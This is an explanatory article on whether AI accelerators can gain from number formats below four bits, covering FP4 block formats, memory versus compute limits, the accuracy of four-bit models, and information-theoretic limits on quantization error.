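# Whether AI accelerators can gain from number formats below four bits

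## What it means to go below four bits

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the multiplications and additions that make up nearly all the work of running a neural network. The usual ones in data centers are NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units. The number of bits a chip uses to represent a number is called the bit width. Narrower numbers take less memory, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller and use less energy, so more circuits fit on a chip. Over roughly a decade, designers went from 32-bit numbers down to 4-bit ones, and this change produced part of the growth in chip speed. It is an open question whether going to three bits, two, or fewer would bring a similar gain.

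Whether an accelerator can gain from formats below four bits depends on whether the chip multiplies the narrow numbers directly or only stores them in memory and widens them before multiplying. Understanding why these differ requires knowing which numbers make up a language model and how a chip uses them.

### Weights, activations and the key-value cache

A large language model is mostly a stack of layers, each holding large tables of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The models of seven to eight billion weights in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) take up 14.5 to 16.1 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new list from the previous one. These intermediate values, called activations, change with every token, while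 the weights stay the same for all tokens and users.

Each output of a layer is a sum of products, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$, where the $w$'s are one row of weights and the $x$'s are activations. A matrix multiplication computes many such sums. For each product, the multiplier circuit has to take in both a weight and an activation.

The third group of numbers comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. For each token, every attention layer computes a "key" and a "value", two further lists of numbers. When a new token arrives, the model multiplies a list computed from it (the query) with all the earlier keys to find out which tokens matter, then mixes the earlier values accordingly. Old keys and values do not change, so the software saves them instead of computing them again, and this store is the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

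$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number},$$

where the 2 stands for keys plus values, and the heads are parallel copies of the mechanism within a layer. With 32 layers, eight key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, a 16-bit cache grows by about 131 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens then needs 4.2 gigabytes, and each user has a separate one.

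### Rounding eight numbers to FP4

Quantization replaces each number by one from a small set of representable values. In Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (November 2026) the simplest case is a format that offers only 3 and 4 in the neighbourhood of 3.2: the number becomes 3, with an error of −0.2. In practice a scale factor comes in as well, a number stored once for a whole block of values. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, write the operation as

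$$X_q = \text{Nearest}(X/s,\ C) \cdot s,$$

that is, divide by the scale $s$, take the nearest member of the set $C$, and multiply by $s$ again to restore the range.

For the four-bit floating-point format FP4, $C$ is very short. One bit gives the sign, two bits give the exponent, and one bit, the mantissa, selects between two values at each exponent. The four exponents give the pairs 0 and 0.5, 1 and 1.5, 2 and 3, and 4 and 6. With the negatives included, the sixteen codes give fifteen distinct values, because two codes represent zero. The values are close together near zero and farther apart at larger magnitudes.

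In a made-up example of eight weights, the largest is 1.20. A scale of 1.20 / 6 = 0.20 maps it to 6, the largest FP4 value.

| Original | Divided by 0.20 | Nearest FP4 value | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| −0.42 | −2.10 | −2 | −0.40 | +0.02 |
| 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.98 | 4.90 | 4 | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| −0.27 | −1.35 | −1.5 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
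| 1.20 | 6.00 | 6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| −0.02 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| 0.56 | 2.80 | 3 | 0.60 | +0.04 |

Seven of the eight weights come back within 0.04 of their original values. The exception, 0.98, falls in the gap between 4 and 6 after scaling and causes almost nine tenths of the squared error. The mean squared error is about 0.0046. Rounding the same weights to three-bit integers, which run from −3 to 3, changes the scale to 0.40 and turns the three smallest weights into zero. The mean squared error is then about 0.0116, two and a half times as much. Such comparisons are often expressed in effective bits, the bit width at which an ideal quantizer would have the same mean squared error.

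If the largest weight in the example were 12.0 instead of 1.20, the scale would have to be 2.0, and five of the other seven weights would round to zero. This is why current formats give each small block its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the values in its block.

### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Two block formats built on FP4 dominate. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), written for a consortium that included Microsoft, AMD, Intel, Meta and NVIDIA, defined MXFP4. An MXFP4 block holds 32 FP4 values and one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. A block therefore takes 8 + 32 × 4 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per value.

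NVIDIA introduced the NVFP4 format with its Blackwell GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*, each block holds 16 four-bit values that share an 8-bit floating-point scale. The scale has three mantissa bits, so it can take values between the powers of two. A block takes 8 + 16 × 4 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per value. The entire matrix also has one 32-bit scale, which adds almost nothing per value when the matrix has millions of entries.

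MXFP4 takes 4.25 storage bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4.5. Storage bits include each value's share of the scale factors, while the bit width, which is 4 in both formats, does not. An eight-billion-weight model that takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits would take up 4.25 gigabytes in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4 if every weight were stored in that format. Two-bit values with NVFP4's scales would need 2.5 storage bits each, so a "two-bit" model would be more than half the size of a "four-bit" one.

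The eight weights above show the benefit of the extra quarter of a bit. Under the MX specification's basic rule, their scale has to be 0.25. Dividing the largest weight, 1.20, by this scale gives 4.8, which rounds to 4 and returns as 1.00. The mean squared error rises to about 0.0063. An NVFP4 scale can be 0.203, close to the desired 0.20.

### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often compute-bound, or limited by the speed of arithmetic, and decode as memory-bound, or limited by how fast data arrives from memory.

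The reason is how many times the chip uses each weight after fetching it from memory. During prefill, it applies each fetched weight to every token of the prompt. During decode for a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so that is one operation per byte, or two if the weight is a single byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same range for single-token decode. A data-center chip can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte.

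*Inference Arithmetic* estimates inference times for a model with 69 billion one-byte weights, assuming the chip runs at full speed throughout. Each second, the chip can perform 3,958 trillion operations and read 6.7 terabytes. Processing a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes 36.6 milliseconds, limited entirely by arithmetic speed. A decode step takes 12.75 milliseconds to read 69.3 gigabytes of weights and 16.1 gigabytes of cache, and produces one new token per user.

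Data centers reduce the imbalance by batching, which means running decode for many users at once so that each fetched weight serves all of them. On the numbers above, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when the chip processes about 295 tokens at once. Batching has no comparable benefit for the cache, because each user's cache is different and the chip must read all of them at every step.

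The rule about the two phases has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, reports that decode gets closer to the arithmetic limit in large batches. At a batch size of 256, the proposed decode chip was slower than simulated H100s, NVIDIA's GPU of the generation before Blackwell. Prefill gets closer to the memory limit when prompts are very short (around 64 tokens) or very long. *FengHuang* (2025) notes that the same happens in models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Even so, in that paper's example, the model Qwen3, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

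### Native arithmetic and compressed storage

Narrower numbers can relieve either limit, by different means. Native arithmetic is multiplication in circuits built for the narrow format itself. In a block format the chip multiplies the four-bit codes with each other, adds up the products, and applies the two blocks' scales once at the end. Narrow codes allow more multipliers, and therefore a higher peak throughput, which is the most multiply and add operations per second that a chip can do in a given format. (Vendors often quote a figure twice as high for matrices that are half zeros; the plain one leaves this sparsity out.)

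Both the weights and the activations have to be narrow to speed up the multiplication. Engineers write W4A4 when both are in 4 bits, and W4A8 for 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. In *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) single out W4A4 as the demanding target because quantizing both operands speeds up the multiplication as well as saving space.

Compressed storage needs less hardware support. The values are stored in few bits, and the chip expands them to a wider format just before it multiplies, so the multiplications run no faster. In their survey *How low-bit inference enables efficient AI*, Dropbox engineers Badri and Shaji (2026) explain that this helps when memory is the bottleneck. When arithmetic is the bottleneck, the extra work of expanding the values can make a model with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations run slower than a plain 16-bit model.

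In the 69-billion-weight example, suppose the weights shrink from 8 bits to 4.5 storage bits and the chip widens them to 8 again without taking extra time. The weights then fill 39 gigabytes, and a decode step falls from 12.75 to about 8.2 milliseconds. The prompt still takes 36.6 milliseconds because the chip does the same number of 8-bit multiplications. If instead the multipliers become twice as fast but the weights still take up the same number of bytes, the prompt takes about 18 milliseconds and the decode step does not change. A native format brings both savings, because operands that are narrow in the multiplier are normally narrow in memory too. Compressed storage shortens only the decode step. Because the weights take less time to read, it also lowers the number of simultaneous tokens at which arithmetic becomes the limit, from 295 to about 166.

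The saving in bits and the gain in speed can differ in size. On NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell system, NVFP4 takes 3.6 times fewer bits than the 16-bit format BF16 but runs up to six times faster, according to Thinking Machines Lab. The saving in bits comes from the format's layout, while the speed depends on how much of the chip NVIDIA gave to four-bit multipliers.

Whether accelerators can gain from going below four bits is therefore at least three questions. Can chips multiply faster with operands narrower than four bits? Can they store the weights in fewer than four bits and multiply in a wider format? Can they do the same with the key-value cache?

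Arithmetic, weight storage and cache storage can have different minimum bit widths. Native three-bit arithmetic would require a model to stay accurate with both its weights and activations rounded to three bits, and a chipmaker would have to build the circuits. Storing weights or a cache in three bits requires only that the model tolerate rounding of the stored values, and that the system have some way to unpack them. Huang and colleagues cite one research method that stores a language model's cache at about 3 bits and another that stores a video model's cache at 2. Current GPUs have no dedicated hardware path for such caches, so software has to expand them.

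How few bits the weights can use also depends on the method. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model, with light calibration at most. Quantization-aware training rounds values during training or fine-tuning, so the weights can adapt to the coarse set. Ternary weights, at the low extreme, are limited to −1, 0 and +1. They need about 1.58 bits each (the base-2 logarithm of three) if the three values are equally common.

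### One user or many

The benefit of using fewer bits also depends on where the model runs. A phone or laptop serves one person, so it uses each weight it fetches during decode for only one token. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) puts one laptop GPU at about 79 operations per byte of bandwidth, while decode needs roughly one multiply-and-add per byte. On such a device, almost any reduction in stored bits speeds up decode, but narrower multipliers would mostly sit idle. Badri and Shaji likewise find that weight-only quantization is better suited to local use with small batches, and quantized activations to long prompts and high-volume serving.

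When a data center processes hundreds of users in a batch, they share each fetch of the weights. The caches and the arithmetic then matter more, so a format that doubles the speed of a phone may help little there. Even in data centers, though, memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

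There are two broad views on how far number formats can usefully shrink. One is that FP4 is the last useful step. Tim Dettmers, a quantization researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, comes close to this view. In November 2024 the trade publication The Decoder reported his view that the field had reached the limits of quantization, and in January 2026 he wrote that he had changed fields in 2024 partly because efficiency research, including quantization, was "hitting diminishing returns". The other view is that useful gains remain below four bits, and people who train ternary models or design chips for them are counting on them. People who hold this view don't all expect the same gains, since someone can expect two-bit weights in memory and still think that multipliers will never get narrower than four bits.

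## How accurate four-bit models are in deployment

The case for going below four bits depends on how well models work at four. As of late 2026, several of the largest open models ship with four-bit weights. These models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer holds many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The four-bit weights are nearly always those of the experts, which account for most of the model's size and tolerate coarse rounding better than the other parts.

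### Which parts of released models are in four bits

OpenAI trained the experts of its gpt-oss models with their weights rounded to MXFP4. The experts hold over 90% of the parameters, according to Huang and colleagues, so the 120-billion-parameter version fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. The activations can use more bits than the weights, and when NVIDIA ran gpt-oss-120B as a comparison for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it kept them in MXFP8, an eight-bit block format.

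The Chinese company Moonshot AI used four-bit integers (INT4) and quantization-aware training for Kimi K2 Thinking. Its later Kimi K2.6 has four-bit weights and 16-bit activations (W4A16), according to *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* (2026), a version that a user compressed further. The *Kimi K3* model card lists MXFP4 weights, MXFP8 activations and quantization-aware training for that 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

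*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar choice. DeepSeek's engineers moved the expert weights to MXFP4 during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text. (Huang and colleagues give the format as NVFP4, but DeepSeek's own account is the better authority.) In each training step, the software rounds a 32-bit master copy of the weights to FP4, then expands the result to FP8 for the multiplication. The indexer, a small component that selects which earlier tokens attention will read, does multiply four-bit numbers by four-bit numbers. Most of the remaining parameters are in FP8, according to DeepSeek's model card.

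NVIDIA goes further in two of its Nemotron models, where Blackwell GPUs multiply four-bit expert weights by four-bit activations. These are the 550-billion-parameter model of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and the 120-billion-parameter Super model of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Lightning, the smaller model in the second release, keeps the activations in its expert layers at 16 bits. The Nemotron models combine attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of a growing cache.

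| Model | Weights in four bits | Activations in those layers | Examples of what stays wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Experts (MXFP4) | 8 bits in NVIDIA's tests | The other parameters, under 10% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Experts | 16 bits | Activations |
| Kimi K3 | MXFP4 weights | 8 bits | Activations |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Experts (MXFP4) | 8 bits in training | Most other parameters (FP8) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Routed experts (NVFP4) | 4 bits on Blackwell | Attention (BF16), Mamba layers (FP8) |
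| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Experts (NVFP4) | 4 bits | Output layer (FP8) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Experts and output layer (NVFP4) | 16 bits | Attention (BF16), Mamba projections (FP8) |

gpt-oss, Kimi and DeepSeek-V4 use four bits mainly for compressed storage, so the two larger Nemotron models are a better test of whether models stay accurate with native four-bit arithmetic.

### What the conversion costs

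The best-known result comes from NVIDIA's conversion of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from FP8 to NVFP4 by post-training quantization. Huang and colleagues report that the model's score fell from 85 to 84 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 81 to 80 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 89 to 91, a difference of less than one problem.

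In August 2026 NVIDIA did the same with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rounding both the weights and the activations of the experts to NVFP4. Among the six scores in NVIDIA (2026), the largest drop was from 76.53 to 75.68, on a test of following instructions. Scores also fell from 51.39 to 50.69 on a test of agents working in a computer terminal, but rose from 68.67 to 69.33 on long-document questions and from 96.49 to 98.25 on simulated customer service. Four of the six scores come from single runs, so chance could explain all of these changes. NVIDIA labels the baseline FP8, but DeepSeek already ships the experts in FP4, so the comparison probably measures little more than the step from 8-bit to 4-bit activations. If so, it is still informative, because native four-bit arithmetic needs that step.

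The results for Nemotron 3 Ultra look worse on long agent tasks. The NVFP4 version scored lower than the BF16 version on the terminal test (53.9 vs. 56.4), a web-browsing test (41.4 vs. 44.4) and a simulated bank help desk (19.2 vs. 22.6). It also scored lower on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs (69.5 vs. 70.7), but higher on the multilingual version of that test (69.1 vs. 67.7). NVIDIA ran the BF16 and NVFP4 models on different releases of the serving software, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the format.

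NVIDIA matched the settings for Nemotron 3.5 Super, and most of those losses are absent there. The median ratio of NVFP4 score to BF16 score across the whole suite was 99.62%. SWE-Bench Verified barely changed (71.10 to 71.07), and the terminal test rose from 60.67 to 62.78. Some scores changed more. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam, the four-bit model lost 3.15 points. This loss looks real, because the other four-bit candidates that NVIDIA tried lost between 1.8 and 3.7. On GDPval, a collection of workplace tasks, the four-bit model gained 5.76 points. Rounding is unlikely to make a model that much better at office work, so scores can probably move by several points for other reasons.

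Some of that accuracy may come from retraining. NVIDIA used quantization-aware distillation, which trains the rounded model to reproduce the original model's output probabilities. On an early version, 200 steps of it raised the median recovery from 97.68% to 99.18%. On the final version, recovery rose from 98.98% to 100.12% for one recipe but fell from 100.00% to 99.14% for another, so differences of one percentage point are evidently close to the noise. Each 100 steps took about 1,000 GPU-hours, which is small compared with the compute needed to train the model.

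Nearly all of these figures come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips that compute in NVFP4. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* provides a small check from outside NVIDIA. Its maker rounded weights and activations to MXFP4 without retraining, and the score on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, fell from 89.62% to 89.05%. The baseline already had four-bit weights, so here too the activations changed most. The test compares the probabilities of the given answers, so the model writes out no reasoning and errors have little chance to accumulate.

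These scores are also all averages, so they don't change if rounding turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, although a user who depended on one of the first five would notice. Counting the changed answers would test more strictly whether the four-bit model behaves like the original.

### Long answers and long documents

A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token depends on the ones before it. An early rounding error could therefore change the reasoning that follows. In NVIDIA's tests, this effect is clearer in the length of the answers than in their correctness.

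NVIDIA counted the tokens Nemotron 3 Ultra generated on five benchmarks at three precisions. GPQA answers averaged 14,408 tokens in BF16, 14,841 with only the weights in four bits, and 15,134 with both weights and activations in four bits. The five benchmark averages added up to about 5% more tokens in the fully four-bit version than in BF16. The scores hardly changed, but users wait for the whole answer, so a format that doubled the speed per token would make answers only about 1.9 times faster.

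For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA reports that average output length across the test suite was 0.44% higher than in BF16, but that figure leaves out the runs of the terminal test that never finished. Roughly 4.5% of runs were runaways of about 700,000 tokens each. Including the unfinished runs brings the increase to 15.7% on that test and 2.99% across the suite. NVIDIA's engineers trace the runaway loops mainly to the expert weights. They also found that rounding the output layer to FP4 left accuracy unchanged but disturbed the narrow margin between stopping and continuing, so they kept that layer at 8 bits.

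NVIDIA compared four-bit experts and an 8-bit cache with BF16 on four long-context tests, and found a clear loss on only one. On the three tests that require the model to find or combine information, the differences were within two standard errors of zero. The fourth, MRCR, requires the model to find one particular item among several similar ones in a text of up to 128,000 tokens. On that test the model lost between 2.7 and 3.6 points, which was 3.6 to 5 standard errors from zero. The engineers think coarse rounding gives many earlier tokens the same attention score, so the model can no longer tell them apart. Keeping the query, key and value computations at 16 bits instead of plain FP8 recovered less than a point.

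NVIDIA saw a similar pattern when it varied the average number of bits per weight in Nemotron 3 Ultra. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the model scored 62.25 at 4.85 bits and 64.69 at 5.03 bits, with some layers moved from four bits to eight. Raising the average to 7.19 bits added almost nothing. Science, coding and instruction-following scores stayed flat over the whole range.

### NVFP4, MXFP4 and INT4

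The three four-bit formats differ in accuracy. The most informative comparison of NVFP4 and MXFP4 comes from training a model from scratch. Huang and colleagues report that MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

Weights already in MXFP4 can be converted to NVFP4 exactly, provided their scales are within NVFP4's range. Each MXFP4 block of 32 values becomes two NVFP4 blocks of 16 with the same power-of-two scale. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 NVFP4* (2026), a user converted about 604 million blocks of the model's weights this way without error. The reverse does not work, because NVFP4 scales can also lie between powers of two.

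MXFP4's coarser scales do make it easier to convert to FP8. The scales are powers of two, and an FP4 value times a power of two fits exactly into FP8 as long as the scales don't differ too much. DeepSeek's engineers checked that theirs don't, which let them reuse their FP8 training software unchanged. NVIDIA could not do the same with NVFP4, because an NVFP4 value times its scale can need more range and more mantissa bits than FP8 has. Casting the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra straight to FP8 caused severe errors. Easier conversion may be part of why Moonshot AI and DeepSeek chose MXFP4.

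INT4 is a closer competitor to FP4 than the market suggests. INT4 spaces its values evenly, while FP4 packs them near zero, so the better choice depends on a block's crest factor, which is its largest magnitude divided by the root mean square of its values. Chen and colleagues calculate that an integer version of NVFP4 (the same blocks and scales, with INT4 values) has less error than NVFP4 when the crest factor is below 2.39. They then measured weights, activations and gradients in Llama-3.1-8B. In blocks of 16, the upper-quartile crest factor was also 2.39, so the two formats were almost tied. After a rotation that spreads out extreme values, it fell to 2.11, which favours the integers. In MXFP4's blocks of 32, the integers need a crest factor below 2.04, but the upper quartile was about 2.36 even after rotation, so FP4 keeps its advantage.

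Accuracy also depends on how the software chooses each scale. In the example of eight weights, most of the error came from 0.98, which fell into the gap between FP4's two largest values, 4 and 6. The Four-Over-Six method maps a block's largest weight to 4 instead of 6 when that gives less error. In the example, this changes the scale to 0.30, so 0.98 rounds to 0.90 and the mean squared error drops from 0.0046 to 0.0021. NVIDIA used the method for the experts of Nemotron 3 Ultra and measured a median reduction of 16.4% in weight error.

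However, reducing the rounding error did not always improve the model. Choosing each scale to minimize the squared error cut the weight error by a further 27.1% but did not consistently improve benchmark scores. When NVIDIA applied Four-Over-Six to a version whose Mamba layers were also in four bits, median recovery was 84.71%, compared with 98.32% with ordinary scaling.

### Training in four bits

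DeepSeek's engineers rounded the expert weights of DeepSeek-V4 to four bits only after the model had learned from raw text. Training in four bits from the start, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Ultra, is harder because the software must also round the gradients, which it uses to update the weights, and small systematic errors can add up over many steps.

In its first large test, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once in NVFP4. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the NVFP4 run's loss stayed close to the FP8 run's throughout. At the end, the FP8 model scored 77.36 on MMLU and the NVFP4 model scored 76.57.

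The NVFP4 runs needed several repairs, most of which NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* describes:

- Sensitive layers stay in 8 or 16 bits.
- A random rotation (a Hadamard transform) mixes the values in a block so that one outlier spreads over all of them. For instance, it can turn 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4. This halves the largest value, and a lower peak allows a smaller scale with finer steps.
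- Stochastic rounding rounds gradients up or down at random, with the closer value more likely, so that 3.2 becomes 3 four times out of five and 4 otherwise, and the average stays right.
- Two-dimensional scaling gives a square of weights one scale, so that each weight rounds to the same value when the backward pass reads the matrix by columns instead of rows.

With these repairs, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens. The share of parameters with gradients of exactly zero grew during training and reached 7% by the end. In a smaller model, training in NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens, and the excess vanished when NVIDIA's engineers switched back to BF16. FP4 had been rounding tiny values to zero. Near the end of the Super run, the engineers tried MXFP8 for 1.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved but the benchmark scores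 did not, so they stayed with NVFP4. Narrower formats would make the problem worse. With ordinary rounding, FP4 rounds anything below 1/24 of its block's largest possible value to zero, and for three-bit integers the threshold is 1/6.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is the largest of these runs, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. NVIDIA took the partly trained model at three points, continued a copy from each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses with those of the four-bit run. The four-bit loss was 0.33% and 0.34% higher at the first two points and 0.03% higher at the third. The third figure is probably less reliable, because training had begun to diverge by then in both precisions. Since switching to BF16 did not stop the divergence, the four-bit format probably did not cause it. NVIDIA did not train a model wholly in BF16 for comparison, and the true gap to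 such a model could be larger, because a model that spent trillions of tokens in NVFP4 may not fully catch up in 74 billion. Still, a gap of a third of a percent is small, and it is smaller than the gaps NVIDIA had seen with smaller models.

### What stays wide in a four-bit model

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra only partly in four bits. It kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers in higher precision, along with the attention projections, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and several smaller parts. In the version for deployment, only the routed experts are in NVFP4. The shared experts, which process every token, and the main Mamba matrices are in FP8, and attention, the embeddings and the output layer are in BF16. The key-value cache is in FP8, and the Mamba layers' running summary is in 16 bits.

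NVIDIA used its software to estimate how much rounding each part of Nemotron 3.5 Super to NVFP4 would increase the model's loss. The output layer accounted for nearly half of the total estimated increase, followed by the attention and Mamba projections. The experts were comparatively robust to rounding.

These exceptions limit how much a narrower format could save. Ultra averages 5.43 bits per weight when only its routed experts are in NVFP4. If everything else is at 16 bits, the experts must hold about 92% of the weights. The other 8% therefore take up about 18% of the storage in the released version, which averages 5.03 bits per weight. If the experts could be stored in two bits with NVFP4's scales, or 2.5 bits per weight in total, they would shrink by 44%, but the whole model would shrink by 37%, from 5.03 bits per weight to about 3.2.

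## How much error the bit width itself forces

Rounding the eight example weights to three-bit integers instead of FP4 made the error two and a half times as large. Better formats could have avoided only some of that increase. Information theory gives a lower limit on the error for any number of bits, and comparing a format's error with that limit shows how much the format could improve.

### The least possible error

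Suppose the values follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with a variance of 1. With $K$ bits per value, the mean squared error $D$ of every quantizer satisfies

$$D \ge 4^{-K}.$$

For Gaussian data, the rate-distortion theorem gives the least possible mean squared error at each bit width. As a fraction of the data's variance, this error is 0.0039 at four bits, 0.0156 at three, 0.0625 at two and 0.25 at one, so each bit removed multiplies it by four. Quantizers can come arbitrarily close to this limit by encoding enough values together. *NestQuant* (Savkin, Porat and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem as the starting point for its quantizer.

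A rough counting argument shows where the four comes from. Treat $n$ values as the coordinates of one point in $n$-dimensional space. When $n$ is large, nearly all such points lie close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{n}$. At $K$ bits per value there are $2^{nK}$ codes, each standing for one point in the space. If the average squared error per value is $D$, a typical point lies within about $\sqrt{nD}$ of some code's point. Balls of that radius around the codes' points must therefore cover nearly all of the ball of radius $\sqrt{n}$. Volume grows with the $n$th power of the radius, so this takes at least about $(1/\sqrt{D})^n$ small balls. Setting $2^{nK} \ge (1/\sqrt{D})^n$ and solving for $D$ gives $D \ge 4^{-K}$.

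The same formula can be turned around to score a quantizer by its measured error:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = -\log_4 D.$$

These are the quantizer's effective bits. If the variance is not 1, the error must first be divided by the variance. The eight example weights have a mean square of 0.373, and FP4's error of 0.0046 is 1.2% of that, which gives 3.17 effective bits. Any bits a format stores beyond its effective bits are wasted, because an ideal code would reach the same error without them.

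### Rounding values one at a time

FP4 and INT4 round each value separately. The best quantizer of this kind is the Lloyd–Max quantizer, which puts each cut-off halfway between neighbouring representable values and sets each representable value to the average of the data that round to it.

With one bit, the cut-off is zero and the two representable values are plus and minus the average magnitude of a Gaussian value, $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$. When every representable value is the average of its group, the error equals the original variance minus the mean square of the restored values, so the error here is $1 - 2/\pi \approx 0.363$. Even the best one-bit rounding therefore provides only $-\log_4 0.363 \approx 0.73$ of a bit.

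Ann, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization*, give the errors for one to four bits, from which the effective bits follow in the same way:

| Bits | Least possible error | Lloyd–Max error | Effective bits | Wasted bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.3634 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.1175 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.0345 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 0.0095 | 3.36 | 0.64 |

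The waste grows with the bit width and levels off at about 0.72 bits, but its share of the bits stored falls from 27% at one bit to 16% at four. A better code can therefore save a larger share of the bits in narrow formats.

The four-bit formats that chips use do worse than Lloyd–Max because their representable values are not in the best places for a Gaussian. *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding* (Balın, 2026) measured 3.15 effective bits for plain FP4, a waste of 0.85 bits. MXFP4 reaches 3.16 and wastes 1.09 of its 4.25 storage bits, so on Gaussian data its scales take up a quarter of a bit and add almost nothing to the score. NVFP4 reaches 3.39 and wastes 1.11 of its 4.5 bits. It can slightly exceed the four-bit Lloyd–Max score because its scales adapt to each block, but those scales take up half a bit. With the same scales and INT4 values in place of FP4, the score rises to 3.53. This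 agrees with the finding of Chen and colleagues that integers do better in blocks of 16 once a rotation has spread out the extreme values.

### Why coding values together helps

Two weights can be plotted as one point, with one weight on each axis. Rounding each weight separately moves that point to a square grid that fills a square, and each grid point has its own code. Gaussian pairs, however, form a round cloud. Both weights are extreme at the corners of the square, which rarely happens, so the codes there are almost unused. In an illustration by Savkin and colleagues, about 32% of the codes lie outside the circle that holds the typical pairs. A hexagonal grid inside a hexagonal boundary lowers this to 15%, and the freed codes can be used to make the grid finer.

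Hexagons have another, smaller advantage. Every pair rounds to the centre of its cell, and a hexagon's corners are closer to its centre than those of a square with the same area. This alone reduces the average squared error by about 4%.

Both advantages come from geometry, so they exist even when the weights are unrelated, and both grow with the number of values coded together. The cells of the E8 lattice, a very regular arrangement of points in eight dimensions, have 14% less error than cubes of equal volume. As the number of dimensions grows, the gain from cell shape approaches 30%, or about 0.25 bits. The rest of the loss comes from unused corners, which take up most of a cube in high dimensions. Ann and colleagues show that small groups already help. At four bits, coding values in pairs reduces the error from 0.0095 to 0.0078, and coding them in triples reduces it to 0.0071. This raises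 the effective bits from 3.36 to 3.50 for pairs and 3.57 for triples.

Rounding values one at a time could avoid the loss from corners if common values had short codes and rare values had long ones, as in a compressed file. But *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) points out that current chips' matrix instructions require the same number of bits for every value.

Research on joint coding has produced three main families of methods.

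AQLM learns a codebook, which is a list of representable groups of weights. In principle this can fit any distribution, but the list grows exponentially with the number of bits per group. Groups of eight weights at two bits per weight need $2^{16}$ = 65,536 entries. At 16 bits per number, these fill a mebibyte, which is too much for a GPU's fastest cache. At four bits per weight, a plain list would need 4.3 billion entries.

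A lattice is regular, so software can calculate much of the codebook instead of storing it. *QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) uses the E8 lattice, whose symmetry reduces a codebook of 65,536 entries to a table of 256. NestQuant uses the same lattice but gives the codebook's boundary the shape of a lattice cell, so it needs no table. *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression* (2026) uses a lattice in 24 dimensions.

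**Trellis codes** let each value depend on bits already stored for its neighbours. *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy code that stores one bit per value. The decoder reads two consecutive bits, then moves along one bit and reads two again. The pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, so the stream 0010110 decodes to 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8.

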